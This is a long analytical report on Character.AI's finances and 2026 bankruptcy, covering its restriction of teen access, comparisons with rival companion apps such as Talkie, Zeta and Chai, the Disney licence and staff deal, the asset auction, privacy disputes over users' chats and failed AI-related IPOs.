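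Revenue might have grown faster if teenagers had kept access to open-ended chat. Subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million a month in January 2024 to about $2 million in July 2025, an average increase of nearly $80,000 a month. At that pace it would have reached about $3 million by August 2026. It reached $2.8 million, so growth slowed only a little. However, the July 2025 figure is approximate, and the company spent more on marketing in the later period, which may have hidden a larger loss from the closure.

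The table estimates the effect another way, by calculating the revenue and compute costs the missing teenagers would have added in August 2026. It uses the earlier estimates per user. The lower figures treat the teenagers as free users, who each brought in 21 cents a month and cost 46 cents in compute. The higher figures treat them as average users, who each brought in 44 cents and cost 58 cents.

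| Teenagers who left | Monthly revenue lost | Monthly compute saved | Effect on the monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.4–0.9 million | Up to $0.9–1.2 million | Between $0.5 million smaller and $0.9 million larger |
| 4 million | $0.8–1.8 million | Up to $1.8–2.3 million | Between $1 million smaller and $1.8 million larger |

The restriction improved the company's finances only if it could stop paying for the chips the teenagers had used. Otherwise, the company lost the teenagers' revenue and saved little. Even in the worst case in the table, the company would still have lost more than $6 million a month if it had kept 4 million teenagers.

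Teenagers probably brought in less revenue than the average user, because few have their own bank cards. They may also have chatted for longer, which would have made them more expensive to serve.

The effect on advertising is harder to judge. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* warned that advertisers could lose access to Generation Alpha, which it considered a valuable audience. Yet most of the growth in advertising revenue came after the restriction. Brands that did not want to appear beside conversations with children may have been more willing to advertise on a chat service for adults. But the company also put advertisements in many more places during that period, which is enough on its own to explain the growth.

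The age checks probably cost little by comparison. If 300,000 adults, a third of those in the earlier example, had left because the model flagged them, the company would have lost about $130,000 a month, at 44 cents each. If an outside firm had charged a dollar per check and all 2.7 million flagged users had taken one, the company would have paid a one-time bill of $2.7 million. The bill would have been lower in practice, because many real teenagers would not have bothered to dispute the result.

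### What the company and outside observers said

Anand expected to lose users. "If it means some users churn, then some users churn", he told TIME, adding that he was willing to bet on building something more compelling. He did not say publicly how much revenue the company could lose. TechCrunch's reporter wrote that the changes could affect the company's profits.

A year later, the company did not name the restriction as a cause in *An Update on Character.ai*, though "regulatory" headwinds could include it. Press accounts of the Adams declaration mention the restriction as part of the company's recent history but give no figure for its financial effect. Outside observers such as PYMNTS and Koebler emphasize running costs instead.

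The restriction may have affected potential buyers more than the monthly accounts. The company was already looking for a buyer when it announced the change. The restriction made it less attractive to anyone who wanted its young audience, and they could see the number of users falling. It should have made the company more attractive to buyers who feared lawsuits, since fewer children would be exposed to new harm, but it did not remove claims over past harm.

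### What data would settle it

The company's records should contain most of the answer. Monthly revenue and hours of use, broken down by users' declared and estimated ages, would show how much revenue teenagers had brought in and how much compute they had used. Cancellations in the weeks around November 25 would show how many subscribers left immediately.

The company removed access gradually, so it could also compare similar teenagers who lost chat on different dates. If those who lost it first stopped visiting while the others continued, the restriction was probably the reason, because advertisements and model changes would have affected both groups.

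A similar comparison could measure how the age checks affected adults. If the age model gave each person a score and flagged everyone above a certain level, people just above that level would have been much like those just below it. Only those above it had to prove their age, so any difference between the two groups in how many stayed or how much they spent would show the effect of the checks.

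## Do other companion chatbots make money?

At least one other company has made a profit. Scatter Lab, the South Korean maker of the role-play app Zeta, reported three profitable quarters up to mid-2025. Chai, another rival, has grown quickly on far less money than Character.AI had, but its published figures don't show whether it makes a profit. The Chinese company MiniMax provides the most detailed accounts. By late 2024, its app Talkie earned almost enough to pay for generating its chatbots' replies, but far too little to pay for its marketing as well.

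### Five services compared

The figures for Talkie come from stock exchange filings. Scatter Lab and Chai announced their own figures. The figures for OOC, an interactive-story app from the South Korean company Wrtn, are an analyst's estimate. Some companies publish only daily users, who are always fewer than monthly users, so the table gives both measures for Character.AI. Its daily measure uses the earlier estimate of 3.6 million users.

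| Service and period | Users | Revenue per month | Revenue per user per month | Main income | Models | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, August 2026 | 12 million monthly | $5.3 million | $0.44 (about $1.50 per daily user) | Subscriptions and advertising | Mostly adapted open-weight models | Loss of $8–9 million a month |
| Talkie and its Chinese version, January–September 2025 | 20.1 million monthly | $2.1 million | $0.10 | Advertising | Own | Gross loss in early 2024, no separate figure for 2025 |
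| Zeta in Japan, December 2025 | Over 200,000 daily | $0.76 million | About $3.80 per daily user | No breakdown | Own | Scatter Lab as a whole profitable in mid-2025 |
| Chai, early 2026 | Over 1 million daily | $5.8–6.7 million | About $6 per daily user | Subscriptions | Trained in-house, partly from open-weight models | No figure |
| OOC, August 2026 (estimate) | No figure | $7.2 million | No figure | Payment by use | Unclear | No figure |

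### Talkie's accounts

MiniMax launched Talkie in 2023 and runs a version for China called Xingye. The draft prospectus for MiniMax's Hong Kong share listing combines the two apps' figures. About 1.4 million people paid for something in the apps between January and September 2025, but they spent only about $5 each. Advertising brought in 60% of the apps' revenue. Character.AI later earned more than four times as much per user.

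Talkie was the only MiniMax consumer app with any revenue in the first nine months of 2024, so the accounts for that period come closest to showing its own costs. MiniMax earned $13.5 million from its consumer apps and spent $16.7 million delivering them, almost all of it on inference. It lost 24 cents for every dollar it earned, before paying for marketing, research or management. Each monthly user brought in about 12 cents a month and cost about 15 cents. These nine-month figures are unaudited.

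Talkie's finances then improved quickly. In the last quarter of 2024, Talkie brought in $5.9 million, while all of MiniMax's consumer apps together cost $6.9 million to deliver (full-year figures minus those for the first nine months). Even if Talkie accounted for all of that cost, its revenue covered 86% of it. Talkie's cost per monthly user had fallen to at most 11 cents.

Character.AI's compute bill in 2026 was about 58 cents per user, at least five times Talkie's. Part of the difference comes from accounting, because Character.AI's figure includes training, while MiniMax, Talkie's developer, counts training as research. Talkie's users may also have spent less time chatting.

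It is harder to tell whether Talkie made a gross profit in 2025, because MiniMax's accounts do not separate its costs from those of Hailuo AI, the company's video generator, which by then earned almost as much. MiniMax's consumer apps together had a gross margin of 4.7% in the first nine months of the year, which means they kept about five cents of each dollar after delivery costs.

MiniMax spent far more on marketing than on generating its chatbots' replies. In the first nine months of 2024, it spent $52.1 million on promotion, almost four times its revenue from consumer apps. That was about 80 cents per new user, and a Talkie user had to stay for more than six months to bring in that much revenue. Most left sooner, since about 66 million people or devices had tried the app by September 2024 and only 12.4 million used it in an average month. A year later, MiniMax had cut promotion by 31%,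 yet Talkie's monthly audience was 62% larger, so some of the earlier spending was probably unnecessary.

MiniMax could afford these losses because investors were backing a much larger business than Talkie. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a loss of $358 million for the period, with $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets remaining. Businesses and developers supplied 63% of its revenue. MiniMax no longer reports Talkie's share of revenue, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026), so its filings don't show whether the app has become profitable.

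### Zeta, Chai and OOC

Scatter Lab had sales of about 5.2 billion won (roughly $3.7 million) a quarter in mid-2025 and an operating margin of 17%, according to a company announcement reported by Financial News (2025). That margin implies a profit of about $200,000 a month. This is small, but it should be what remained after salaries and marketing, unlike Talkie's gross figures. The results cover only part of a year.

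Zeta's later growth came partly from Japan. Its revenue there passed 1.1 billion won in December 2025 and reached about 75 million won a day by early 2026, twice December's daily average, according to Digital Today (2026). Heavy spending to attract users can turn a profit back into a loss even as revenue grows, so the 2025 margin may not have lasted.

Chai's revenue is about as large as Character.AI's was. A company press release, PRUnderground's *CHAI AI, Backed by CoreWeave and AMD, Hits $80M ARR* (2026), reported that Chai's annual recurring revenue (ARR) was more than $80 million by the end of March 2026. Companies usually calculate ARR by multiplying the latest month's subscription income by 12. Chai's website gives $70 million a year for 2026. Neither source gives a profit figure.

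Chai's fundraising suggests that its losses have been modest. The company has raised just over $55 million, according to *Chai*, a profile on the jobs site Simplify that reprints the company's press releases. That would have covered Character.AI's losses for less than seven months at the August 2026 rate, whereas Chai has operated since 2021. But Chai's investors include the chip maker AMD and the cloud provider CoreWeave, and suppliers can also help a young company with credit or low prices.

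Chai's compute bill could still take up most of its revenue. It runs 5,000 AI chips, so its revenue of $70 million a year equals $1.60 per chip per hour. If each chip cost $1 an hour, compute would take 63% of revenue and leave about $2.2 million a month for everything else. If each cost $2 an hour, Chai would spend more on compute than it earned. It has few staff to pay, with a team of only 15 to 20 engineers.

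Wrtn may be growing faster than either. Sacra's *Wrtn* estimates that the company earned $33 million in 2025, up from $2.2 million the year before. Sacra's *CHAI's Inference Infrastructure Advantage* estimates that by August 2026 Wrtn's OOC alone was earning $7.2 million a month, more than Character.AI earned in its best month. This revenue shows that people will pay for long role-play sessions, but without a figure for costs, it is unclear whether those sessions are profitable.

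### What changes the income or cost of a user

Wrtn charges for its story apps by use, so a customer who doubles their hours pays twice as much, unlike a Character.AI subscriber on a flat fee. Heavy users are therefore the most profitable customers, provided the price of a message is higher than its cost.

*The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) found that the top 10% of spenders accounted for about half of the AI spending observed on US consumer cards. These customers disproportionately bought coding, productivity and creative tools, so companion apps may have fewer of them. Moore works for Andreessen Horowitz, which led Character.AI's 2023 funding round.

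Replika, an older companion app, has far fewer users than Character.AI but earns more from each because it relies more on subscriptions, according to Sacra. Free apps depend on advertising, which earned Talkie about 6 cents per user per month in 2025 and Character.AI about 21 cents in August 2026. Talkie is popular in the Philippines and Mexico as well as the United States, and advertisers generally pay less to reach people in poorer countries.

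Adult content can make people more willing to pay. Smaller services such as JanitorAI and DreamGF attract users whom stricter apps turn away, because their chatbots will stay in character through erotic or taboo scenes. Sacra's *Stack Ownership Shapes Character AI* argues that customers are partly paying for this permissiveness, but it gives no revenue figures for these services. Moore left apps designed mainly for sexual content out of the 2026 rankings.

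The income from such content depends partly on app stores. By January 12, 2027, Apple will require an 18+ rating for companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interactions, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends* (2026). That rating may not be enough to keep an app in the store. Talkie already had one when Apple removed it worldwide in November 2026, after news reports that its characters had sent sexualised messages to children. Chai's iPhone app disappeared from the store on October 22, according to Simplify, which does not give a reason. Chai moved users to a website that kept their chats and subscriptions, but it must now find new iPhone customers without Apple's store.

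Sacra attributes Chai's growth partly to its use of small models, which are cheaper to run. Chai's first in-house model, in February 2023, had 6 billion parameters, but in December 2025 the company added two with 235 billion. These use only about 22 billion parameters for each token, so they need about as much computation per token as the 24-billion-parameter models Chai adopted in 2024, but much more memory.

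Chai says upgrading its models raised both revenue and time spent on the app by 25%. If so, the company earned more per user but the same amount per hour of chat. The upgrade improved its finances only if an hour of chat cost no more on the new models than on the old ones, or if the extra revenue helped pay for salaries and other fixed costs.

Whatever the size of its models, Chai also uses computing power to write replies it discards. In December 2023 it began having its models write eight possible replies to a message, with another model choosing the best. This may explain why Chai advertises about a billion messages a day, which would be 1,000 per user if it had a million daily users. If the count includes the seven rejected replies, the number falls to a more believable 125. If Chai instead has far more than a million daily users, its revenue per daily user is lower than the table suggests.

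Apps can also rent a finished model from another company and pay for each token. Sacra notes that this lets a niche app launch quickly but leaves it exposed to the supplier's prices and rules. The price also includes the supplier's profit. A company that runs an open-weight model on rented chips, as Character.AI did, avoids that markup but must keep those chips in use.

Training a model from scratch gives a company the most control, but it can cost far more than running the model. MiniMax spent $142.4 million on computing for training in the first nine months of 2025, more than seven times what Talkie earned. It could spread that cost over its video, audio and business products. Scatter Lab has no comparable range of products, but it also built its own language model. Financial News reports that avoiding outside suppliers lowered its operating costs. A model that only has to tell stories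 in Korean and Japanese probably needs much less training than one meant to compete with the leading general models.

A chatbot company with mostly young users can make a profit. In October 2024, 87% of Zeta's users were in their teens and twenties, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Zeta' with AI Character Conversations Reaches 1 Million Users*. The average user spent 130 minutes a day on the app, close to the 120 minutes reported for Character.AI. Zeta's developer, Scatter Lab, reported a profit the following year. Its published figures do not separate teenagers from adults in their twenties, who can more easily pay.

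The legal cost of having young users differs between countries. Scatter Lab built its business in South Korea and Japan and had only begun a closed test in the United States by early 2026, according to The Investor. So it had faced little of the American litigation that made Character.AI hard to sell. In July 2026, China banned intimate relationships between companion chatbots and minors.

### Can companion chat pay for its compute?

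Koebler's conclusion that Character.AI's business was unsustainable fits a broader argument that companion chatbots cannot cover their costs, because people talk for hours and mostly pay nothing. Talkie had the same problem as Character.AI. It had millions of users but lost money on its replies to them for most of 2024. Talkie's developer, MiniMax, has since concentrated on coding and business customers.

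The market is also small. Companion apps together earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS, or about $50 million a month. Character.AI's costs of $13–14 million a month equaled more than a quarter of that. The comparison is slightly unfair because Character.AI also earned money on its website and from advertising, which counts of mobile revenue often leave out. The market has also grown quickly, and three years earlier it was less than a twelfth as large.

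The opposing argument, as Sacra puts it, is that a companion app can cover its compute costs by charging more or serving each chat more cheaply. Its proponents usually recommend focusing on paying adults and using small models. Zeta is the best evidence that some version of the business works, but many of its users are young, and Scatter Lab's announcement doesn't make clear how large its model is. Chai's experience supports charging more, although the company has moved to larger models and may spend most of its revenue on chips.

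Talkie's accounts are evidence against the claim that compute costs alone make the business impossible. By late 2024, Talkie needed little more than 10 cents a month from each user to pay for inference, and advertising and a small number of subscribers could almost cover that. This revenue could not also cover the cost of finding new users and Talkie's share of training costs, both of which a company with no other products has to pay.

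Character.AI could have come close to breaking even if it had earned as much per user as some of its rivals. If its estimated 3.6 million daily users had each brought in $3.80 a month, as Zeta's did in Japan, it would have earned about $13.7 million in August 2026, roughly what it cost to run. At Chai's reported figure of about $6, it would have earned more than $21 million and made a profit. But Character.AI's audience was spread around the world, and many of its free users would have left if it had charged them that much.

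Cheaper inference would have helped less. If Character.AI had matched Talkie's cost of 11 cents per user, it would have spent about $1.3 million a month on inference and still lost $2–4 million in August. It also needed more revenue per user or far lower spending on everything besides compute.

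## What did Disney and the auction buyer pay for?

Disney agreed to pay Character Technologies $20 million for a license to some of its technology and for some of its legal claims. Disney budgeted nine times as much to employ the people who had built that technology. A new company owned by an investment fund won the auction for the app with a bid worth just over $32 million. The two bids together equal about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation. Both sales were awaiting court approval in early December 2026.

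### From a legal threat to a license

In September 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters. Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told CNBC that Character.AI had corrected the problem soon afterwards (Fortune, 2025).

On September 18, 2026, Disney signed two agreements with Character.AI. The same day, *Disney hires ex-CEO of AI company it accused of copyright infringement* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Disney was hiring Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's former CEO. He became Disney's first company-wide chief technology officer and started ten days before the bankruptcy filing, according to *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (Lang, 2026).

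One agreement gave Disney a period of exclusive negotiation and covered its advance payment, $7.5 million of the eventual $20 million. The other was a transition services agreement, in which one company helps keep another's systems running after a handover. It presumably let engineers who moved to Disney continue supporting the app.

The company was negotiating with one other party that month. Rijo, citing the banker's declaration, reports that a committee of independent directors compared the two proposals on how likely each was to go through and whether the company could still run its platform safely afterwards. The directors' independence mattered because the chief executive was about to work for one of the bidders.

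### $180 million for the staff

According to a court filing quoted in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026), Disney made its deal conditional on up to six key employees, including the chief executive, accepting jobs. It also promised to offer jobs to at least 60 others.

Disney estimated that about 65 people would cost it $60 million a year in salary, bonuses and shares. It set aside another $30 million in retention payments for those who were still there on the first and second anniversaries of their hiring. It estimated that pay and retention would total about $180 million over three years.

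Press accounts differ on whether the $30 million is part of that total. *Character.AI绝大部分员工有望被迪士尼雇佣，前三年总计可获 1.8 亿美元薪酬* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, treats it as extra, while the wording in the court filing includes it. But three years at $60 million plus the $30 million pool would come to $210 million, so Disney presumably expected some people to leave.

Rijo calculates that Disney's average is roughly $923,000 per person per year. Character Technologies had been spending about $350,000 per employee on salaries and benefits. Disney's figure is higher partly because it includes shares and the other does not.

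None of this money goes to the bankrupt company, so its creditors have no claim on it. California, where Character Technologies was based, bars most contracts that would stop people from joining a competitor, so Disney could have recruited the same engineers without paying their employer anything. Disney still needed a license to use the company's code, because engineers can't legally take their employer's code with them when they change jobs.

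By the time of the filing, 66 of the 86 employees had accepted. The company expected only eight people to stay through the bankruptcy case and told the court it would probably shut down after a sale, according to Rijo.

### What the $20 million buys

Disney's license covers nine patents and the code that Character Technologies used to train its models, filter their output and deliver replies to users. It does not cover the app, the brand, the finished models or anything users wrote. The license is perpetual and non-exclusive, so Disney can use the code indefinitely and whoever buys the app can use it too.

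This suited Disney, which has its own characters and can train its own models to play them. Owning years of private conversations, many of them with teenagers, would have exposed a family entertainment company to the kind of legal trouble that had scared off other buyers.

Disney is also buying what the company's auction announcement calls "certain Company claims". These are rights to sue that belong to Character Technologies, as opposed to lawsuits against it. There are several reasons why Disney might want them:

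- **Claims against Disney.** Bankruptcy law lets a company recover property that it gave up for too little in the two years before it filed. Creditors might argue that the September agreements did this. If Disney owned the claim, nobody could use it against Disney.
- **Claims against its new employees.** A bankrupt company can sue its former managers for breaching their duties. Disney now employs several of those managers.
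- **Claims against outsiders.** Someone with a non-exclusive license usually can't sue others for copying the technology. Buying the claims could give Disney that right for past copying.

The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* reports that the proposed court order for the Disney sale also includes releases, which are promises not to pursue particular claims. The releases make it more likely that Disney wanted to protect itself from legal claims. Disney offered one price for the license and the claims together, so the technology alone may have been worth less than $20 million to it.

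### Did Disney's hiring cause the bankruptcy?

The hiring probably determined when the company filed for bankruptcy, but the company was already likely to fail. Its previous bankers had looked for a buyer and ended their search without finding one in August 2026, the month before the Disney agreements.

Even without Disney's advance payment, Character Technologies had enough cash to cover roughly six months of losses at August's rate. It filed for bankruptcy within weeks of losing most of its staff, and reportedly did so at Disney's request.

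According to 杨, the company told the court that morale was extremely low and that employees had been close to leaving en masse. This is plausible because people had been resigning for some time, but the company was also trying to justify its deal with Disney.

Without Disney's offer, the company's best chance would have been to keep raising revenue and cutting compute costs until it broke even. That plan depended on engineers who could make the models cheaper to run. Once those engineers had accepted jobs at Disney, the company had to abandon the plan and find a buyer for whatever remained.

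The exclusive period also delayed the search for the auction buyer. Rijo reports that the company's new bank, Houlihan Lokey, could not begin marketing the assets until the period ended. By then most of the staff had left, and bidders had about six weeks to prepare.

### The auction

State attorneys general objected that the sale process favoured Disney over other potential buyers. The judge let the process go ahead, according to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish report that cites Reuters. He moved the deadline for bids from November 20, the date the company wanted, to November 24.

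A competing bidder would have had to offer at least $21.7 million for Disney's license. Disney won the auction at its original price of $20 million.

*Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that the platform would shut down completely without a separate buyer. On November 14 the company named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had registered in Delaware the day before. *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) called it a "mystery company". *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reported that it belongs to Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

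Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. Its bid covered the app, the models, users' chats and the accounts with advertising networks, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026). It raised its cash offer to $24.7 million at the auction on December 1. Immersive Holdings LLC offered $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration and became the backup bidder, so it can buy the platform if the first sale falls through.

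In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued the winning bid at more than $32 million. The non-cash part, a little over $7 million, is probably mostly debts and contracts that the buyer will take over.

| What | Who gets it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| About 65 employees | Disney | About $180 million over three years, paid to the employees |
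| License to code and nine patents, plus certain claims | Disney | $20 million |
| Brand, website, apps, models, adult users' accounts and chats | Smirks and Pangs | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |
| Accounts and data of under-18 users | Not part of either sale | None |

The bidding is some of the best evidence on why the earlier search failed. Once buyers could acquire the platform without the lawsuits, at least two competed for it and more than doubled the opening price. This supports the banker's view that the lawsuits had kept buyers away. But the price was also far lower than anything the company had sought in 2025, and that alone could have attracted buyers.

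### Was $32 million a low price?

Smirks and Pangs bid about six months' revenue, at August's rate, for the platform. In 2025, Character.AI had hoped investors would value it at 33 times its annual revenue. The two winning bids total about $52 million, compared with the company's $1 billion valuation in March 2023 and the $2.5 billion implied by the share price in the Google deal.

These comparisons slightly exaggerate the fall, because the earlier valuations covered the whole company, including its staff and cash. The auction buyers got neither, and the company still had tens of millions of dollars in the bank.

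The two bids were slightly higher than the company's own estimate. Its petition listed total assets of no more than $100 million, including about $59 million in cash, leaving no more than about $41 million for everything else. The bids came to about $44.5 million, not counting the $7.5 million Disney had already paid.

Smirks and Pangs' cash offer came to about $2 for each of the service's 12 million monthly users. The maker of the rival app Talkie had spent about 80 cents on marketing for each new user, most of whom soon left. So $2 is not obviously cheap for an active user, particularly one who costs more to serve than they bring in.

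Even without the lawsuits and the old payroll, a new owner would lose nearly $1 million a month on compute alone. It would also have to hire engineers to replace those who had left for Disney. Bidders had to budget for these costs on top of the purchase price.

### What might creditors recover?

Creditors could recover most of what the company owes them unless the courts add large damages to its debts. The table shows an estimate of how much money would be left if both sales closed on December 31 and the company kept losing money at August's rate until then. The estimate includes a guess at the cost of the bankruptcy.

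| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the filing | $59.4 million | $59.4 million |
| Operating losses, October 12 to December 31 | −$24 million | −$21 million |
| Rest of Disney's payment | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Cash from Smirks and Pangs | $24.7 million | $24.7 million |
| Bankruptcy lawyers and advisers | −$10 million | −$5 million |
| Left for creditors | $63 million | $71 million |

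The losses may have been smaller, because the company had far fewer people to pay after September.

The company estimated its liabilities at $50–100 million. If they were $50 million, creditors would receive full payment and $13–21 million would remain for shareholders. Since employees owned the company, some of that money could go to people who now work for Disney. If liabilities were $100 million, creditors would receive 63–71 cents for each dollar they were owed.

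Undecided lawsuits could change this. If ordinary debts came to $75 million and families won or settled for another $200 million, everyone owed money would receive about 25 cents on the dollar. Insurance might pay part of the families' claims and leave more for the other creditors.

The non-cash part of the winning bid helps some creditors more than others. If Smirks and Pangs takes over a supplier's contract, it normally has to pay that supplier's overdue bills in full, but a family with a damages claim would have to wait for a share of the cash.

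### Who may have the users' conversations?

On October 14, two days after the filing, attorneys general for 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any sale of the app or its data. As Rijo reports, they include:

- effective age checks;
- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- no training of models on chats beyond what users agreed to;
- advertising opt-outs that apply to a user's whole account, so that people do not have to repeat them on each device.

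The states also reserved the right to ask for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the court on a sale of personal data. Bankruptcy law provides for one when a company wants to sell such data in a way its privacy policy does not allow.

The company's standard 48-page contract for bidders omitted all nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent from users. Its promises about users' privacy expire when the sale closes, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). After that, users would have to rely on privacy law, the buyer's policy and anything the judge added to the order.

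Most people outside the case had little time to react, because the deadline for objecting to the sale was November 18, four days after the company identified Smirks and Pangs. The court's rules allowed objections to a new winner after the auction, but not to one already named as an opening bidder.

The Consumer Federation of America wrote to the judge on November 12, before anyone knew who the bidder was. Ben Winters, its director of AI and privacy, warned that data brokers, advertising technology companies and surveillance contractors could abuse the chats. Users had written about their health, sexuality, money and families, and some had uploaded their voices or photographs. In the federation's tests, the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters had all told a researcher that the conversation was confidential, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026).

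Winters also argued that the models contain what users wrote, because the company trained them on the chats. Deleting the chat records would not undo that training. He cited precedents for "algorithmic disgorgement", in which a regulator makes a company delete a model built on improperly obtained data. He did not ask the judge for a particular order in the letter.

In late November, a coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale of the chats. They warned that the sale could give the buyer private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, according to Faisal.

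The company replied in its auction announcement that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs would run the service and needed the accounts so that people could keep their characters and chat histories. It also said that no accounts of under-18 users, or associated data, would transfer.

Leaving out minors' chats is a real concession, but the company cannot exclude minors it has recorded as adults, so the buyer would get their chats. The announcement also leaves unclear what happens to messages a user wrote at 15 if that user has since turned 18.

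The exclusion does not address the models Smirks and Pangs is buying either, which may have been trained on teenagers' conversations before the company closed open-ended chat to minors. It also meets none of the four conditions listed above, which concern how a new owner would run the service.

### Did these limits lower the price?

Leaving out under-18 accounts probably cost the estate very little. They make up just under a tenth of US accounts and would be worth about $2.4 million if the cash price were split evenly across accounts. They are worth much less than that because their owners can no longer use the main feature and many have surely stopped visiting.

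The price also rose after the states objected. Smirks and Pangs made its opening offer a month after the October notice, when any bidder could have read the nine conditions, and later raised it by $14.7 million. The conditions may still have lowered the price, because both bidders may have offered less from the start to allow for the cost of meeting them.

If users had to agree before their chats were transferred, a buyer running the app could ask them when they next logged in. It would mainly lose the accounts of people who never came back, which bring in no subscription or advertising revenue. A data broker or a company looking for training material would lose much more, because an abandoned conversation can be as useful to them as a recent one. If such buyers stayed away because of the states, their absence may have lowered the price, but protecting users would have required keeping them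 out anyway.

Losing the staff probably reduced the price more. In August a buyer could have bought a working company with more than 80 employees, but by November bidders were competing for an app that a handful of people were keeping online.

### What the court had still to decide

The judge was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, a few days later than first planned. He could approve them as proposed, reject them, or approve the platform sale subject to some of the states' conditions. If those conditions led Smirks and Pangs to withdraw, Immersive Holdings could buy the platform, though it would presumably face the same conditions.

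The company expected to complete both sales around December 31, two weeks after the original deadline in Disney's agreement. Disney must therefore have agreed to an extension or would need to.

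## Was the bankruptcy part of a wider retreat from AI companies?

The bankruptcy was probably not part of a wider retreat. At least five companies with ties to AI postponed or withdrew stock market listings between mid-September and mid-October 2026, around the time Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. But the company had been looking for money since the summer of 2025, and it failed to find any while investors were still paying fast-rising prices for other AI companies.

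### The listings that failed that autumn

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The table lists the postponed and abandoned IPOs alongside Character.AI's bankruptcy. It also includes OpenAI, which decided against listing in 2026.

| Company | Business | Date in 2026 | What happened | Size | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models | By September 13 | Ruled out an IPO in 2026 | No figure | Safety |
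| Holtec | Nuclear power | September 17 | Postponed its IPO, withdrew it on September 25 | $900 million | Market conditions, including worries about AI |
| SoftBank's energy business | Energy | By September 21 | Postponed its IPO | No figure | Investors balked |
| Oura | Smart rings | September 29 | Postponed its IPO | Up to $2.2 billion | Market uncertainty |
| Firmus | AI data centres | October 9 | Withdrew its IPO | $5 billion | Market volatility and conditions |
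| AirTrunk | Data centres | October 13 | Reportedly paused the listing of a property trust | About $1.5 billion | None given |
| Character Technologies | Companion chatbots | October 12 | Filed for Chapter 11 | $50–100 million in liabilities | High costs, possible lawsuit liabilities, regulators |

Holtec does not make AI, but investors had expected data centres to need a lot of new electricity. Nuclear Engineering International's *Holtec suspends IPO plans* (2026) links the IPO's postponement to cooling sentiment towards AI data centres. Holtec's chief executive also said concerns about the AI sector had played a part, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec postpones planned stock market launch* (2026).

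That month, investors balked at the energy business of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, but were eager to buy the high-risk bonds that would pay for its stake in OpenAI. *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026) concluded that the main AI investments were holding up while smaller deals further down the chain looked fragile.

Oura is only loosely an AI company. Dina (2026) reported in *‘We have the luxury of choosing our moment’* that it was profitable, had 5.7 million paying members and expected its revenue to grow by 90%. The title quotes Oura's explanation for the delay, but Character Technologies could not choose its timing.

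Firmus was the largest case. According to *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO* (Murdoch and Chen, 2026), its offering would have been the second-largest sale of new shares in Australian history. When demand was lukewarm, the company said it would raise money privately instead.

WeAre8, which runs a social media platform that uses AI to moderate posts, also filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware, as Character Technologies had. It owed lenders more than $32 million and planned to sell all its assets, according to Law360's *AI-Moderated Social App Hits Ch. 11 With $32M Debt*. But WeAre8 didn't sell AI as its product, so its failure is weak evidence about demand for AI.

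### Why investors refused

Most of the failed listings fell through because of disputes about price. Firmus wanted investors to value it at $30.6 billion, nearly three times what private investors had agreed to in early August. AAP's *Hero to zero* (2026) reports that investors questioned this valuation for a company that started out mining Bitcoin.

Firmus planned data centres with a total capacity of one gigawatt but was operating only 42 megawatts, according to 虎嗅网's *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. At the price it wanted, investors would have paid about A$1 billion for each megawatt in operation. The company considered cutting its share price by a quarter, but that would still have valued it at more than twice its August valuation. A strategist at the research firm Morningstar estimated that its debt could reach $30 billion once it had built all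 the planned data centres.

Oura, by contrast, could not agree on a valuation with investors, even though they had ordered about four times as many shares as it was offering. It wanted up to $15.6 billion, or about 13 times its revenue over the previous year. About 80% of that revenue came from selling rings, and investors usually pay less for hardware revenue than for subscription revenue, which is easier to predict.

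虎嗅网 argues that private investors had taken most of the gains before these companies went public. An index of US venture capital funds returned 21.1% in 2025, while technology companies that listed in the United States that year lost an average of 7.3% by mid-December. The two figures measure different things, but they help explain why stock market investors had become wary.

The US Federal Reserve added to the pressure by raising its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point on September 16, the day before Holtec's postponement. Higher rates make profits expected many years from now worth less today, and make it more expensive to borrow for data centres and power stations.

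These causes have little in common with those of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The reasons given for the failed listings include neither lawsuits nor competition from larger AI companies. High compute prices hurt Character.AI because it rented compute, but they benefit Firmus and AirTrunk, which supply data centres.

### Could the retreat have reached Character.AI?

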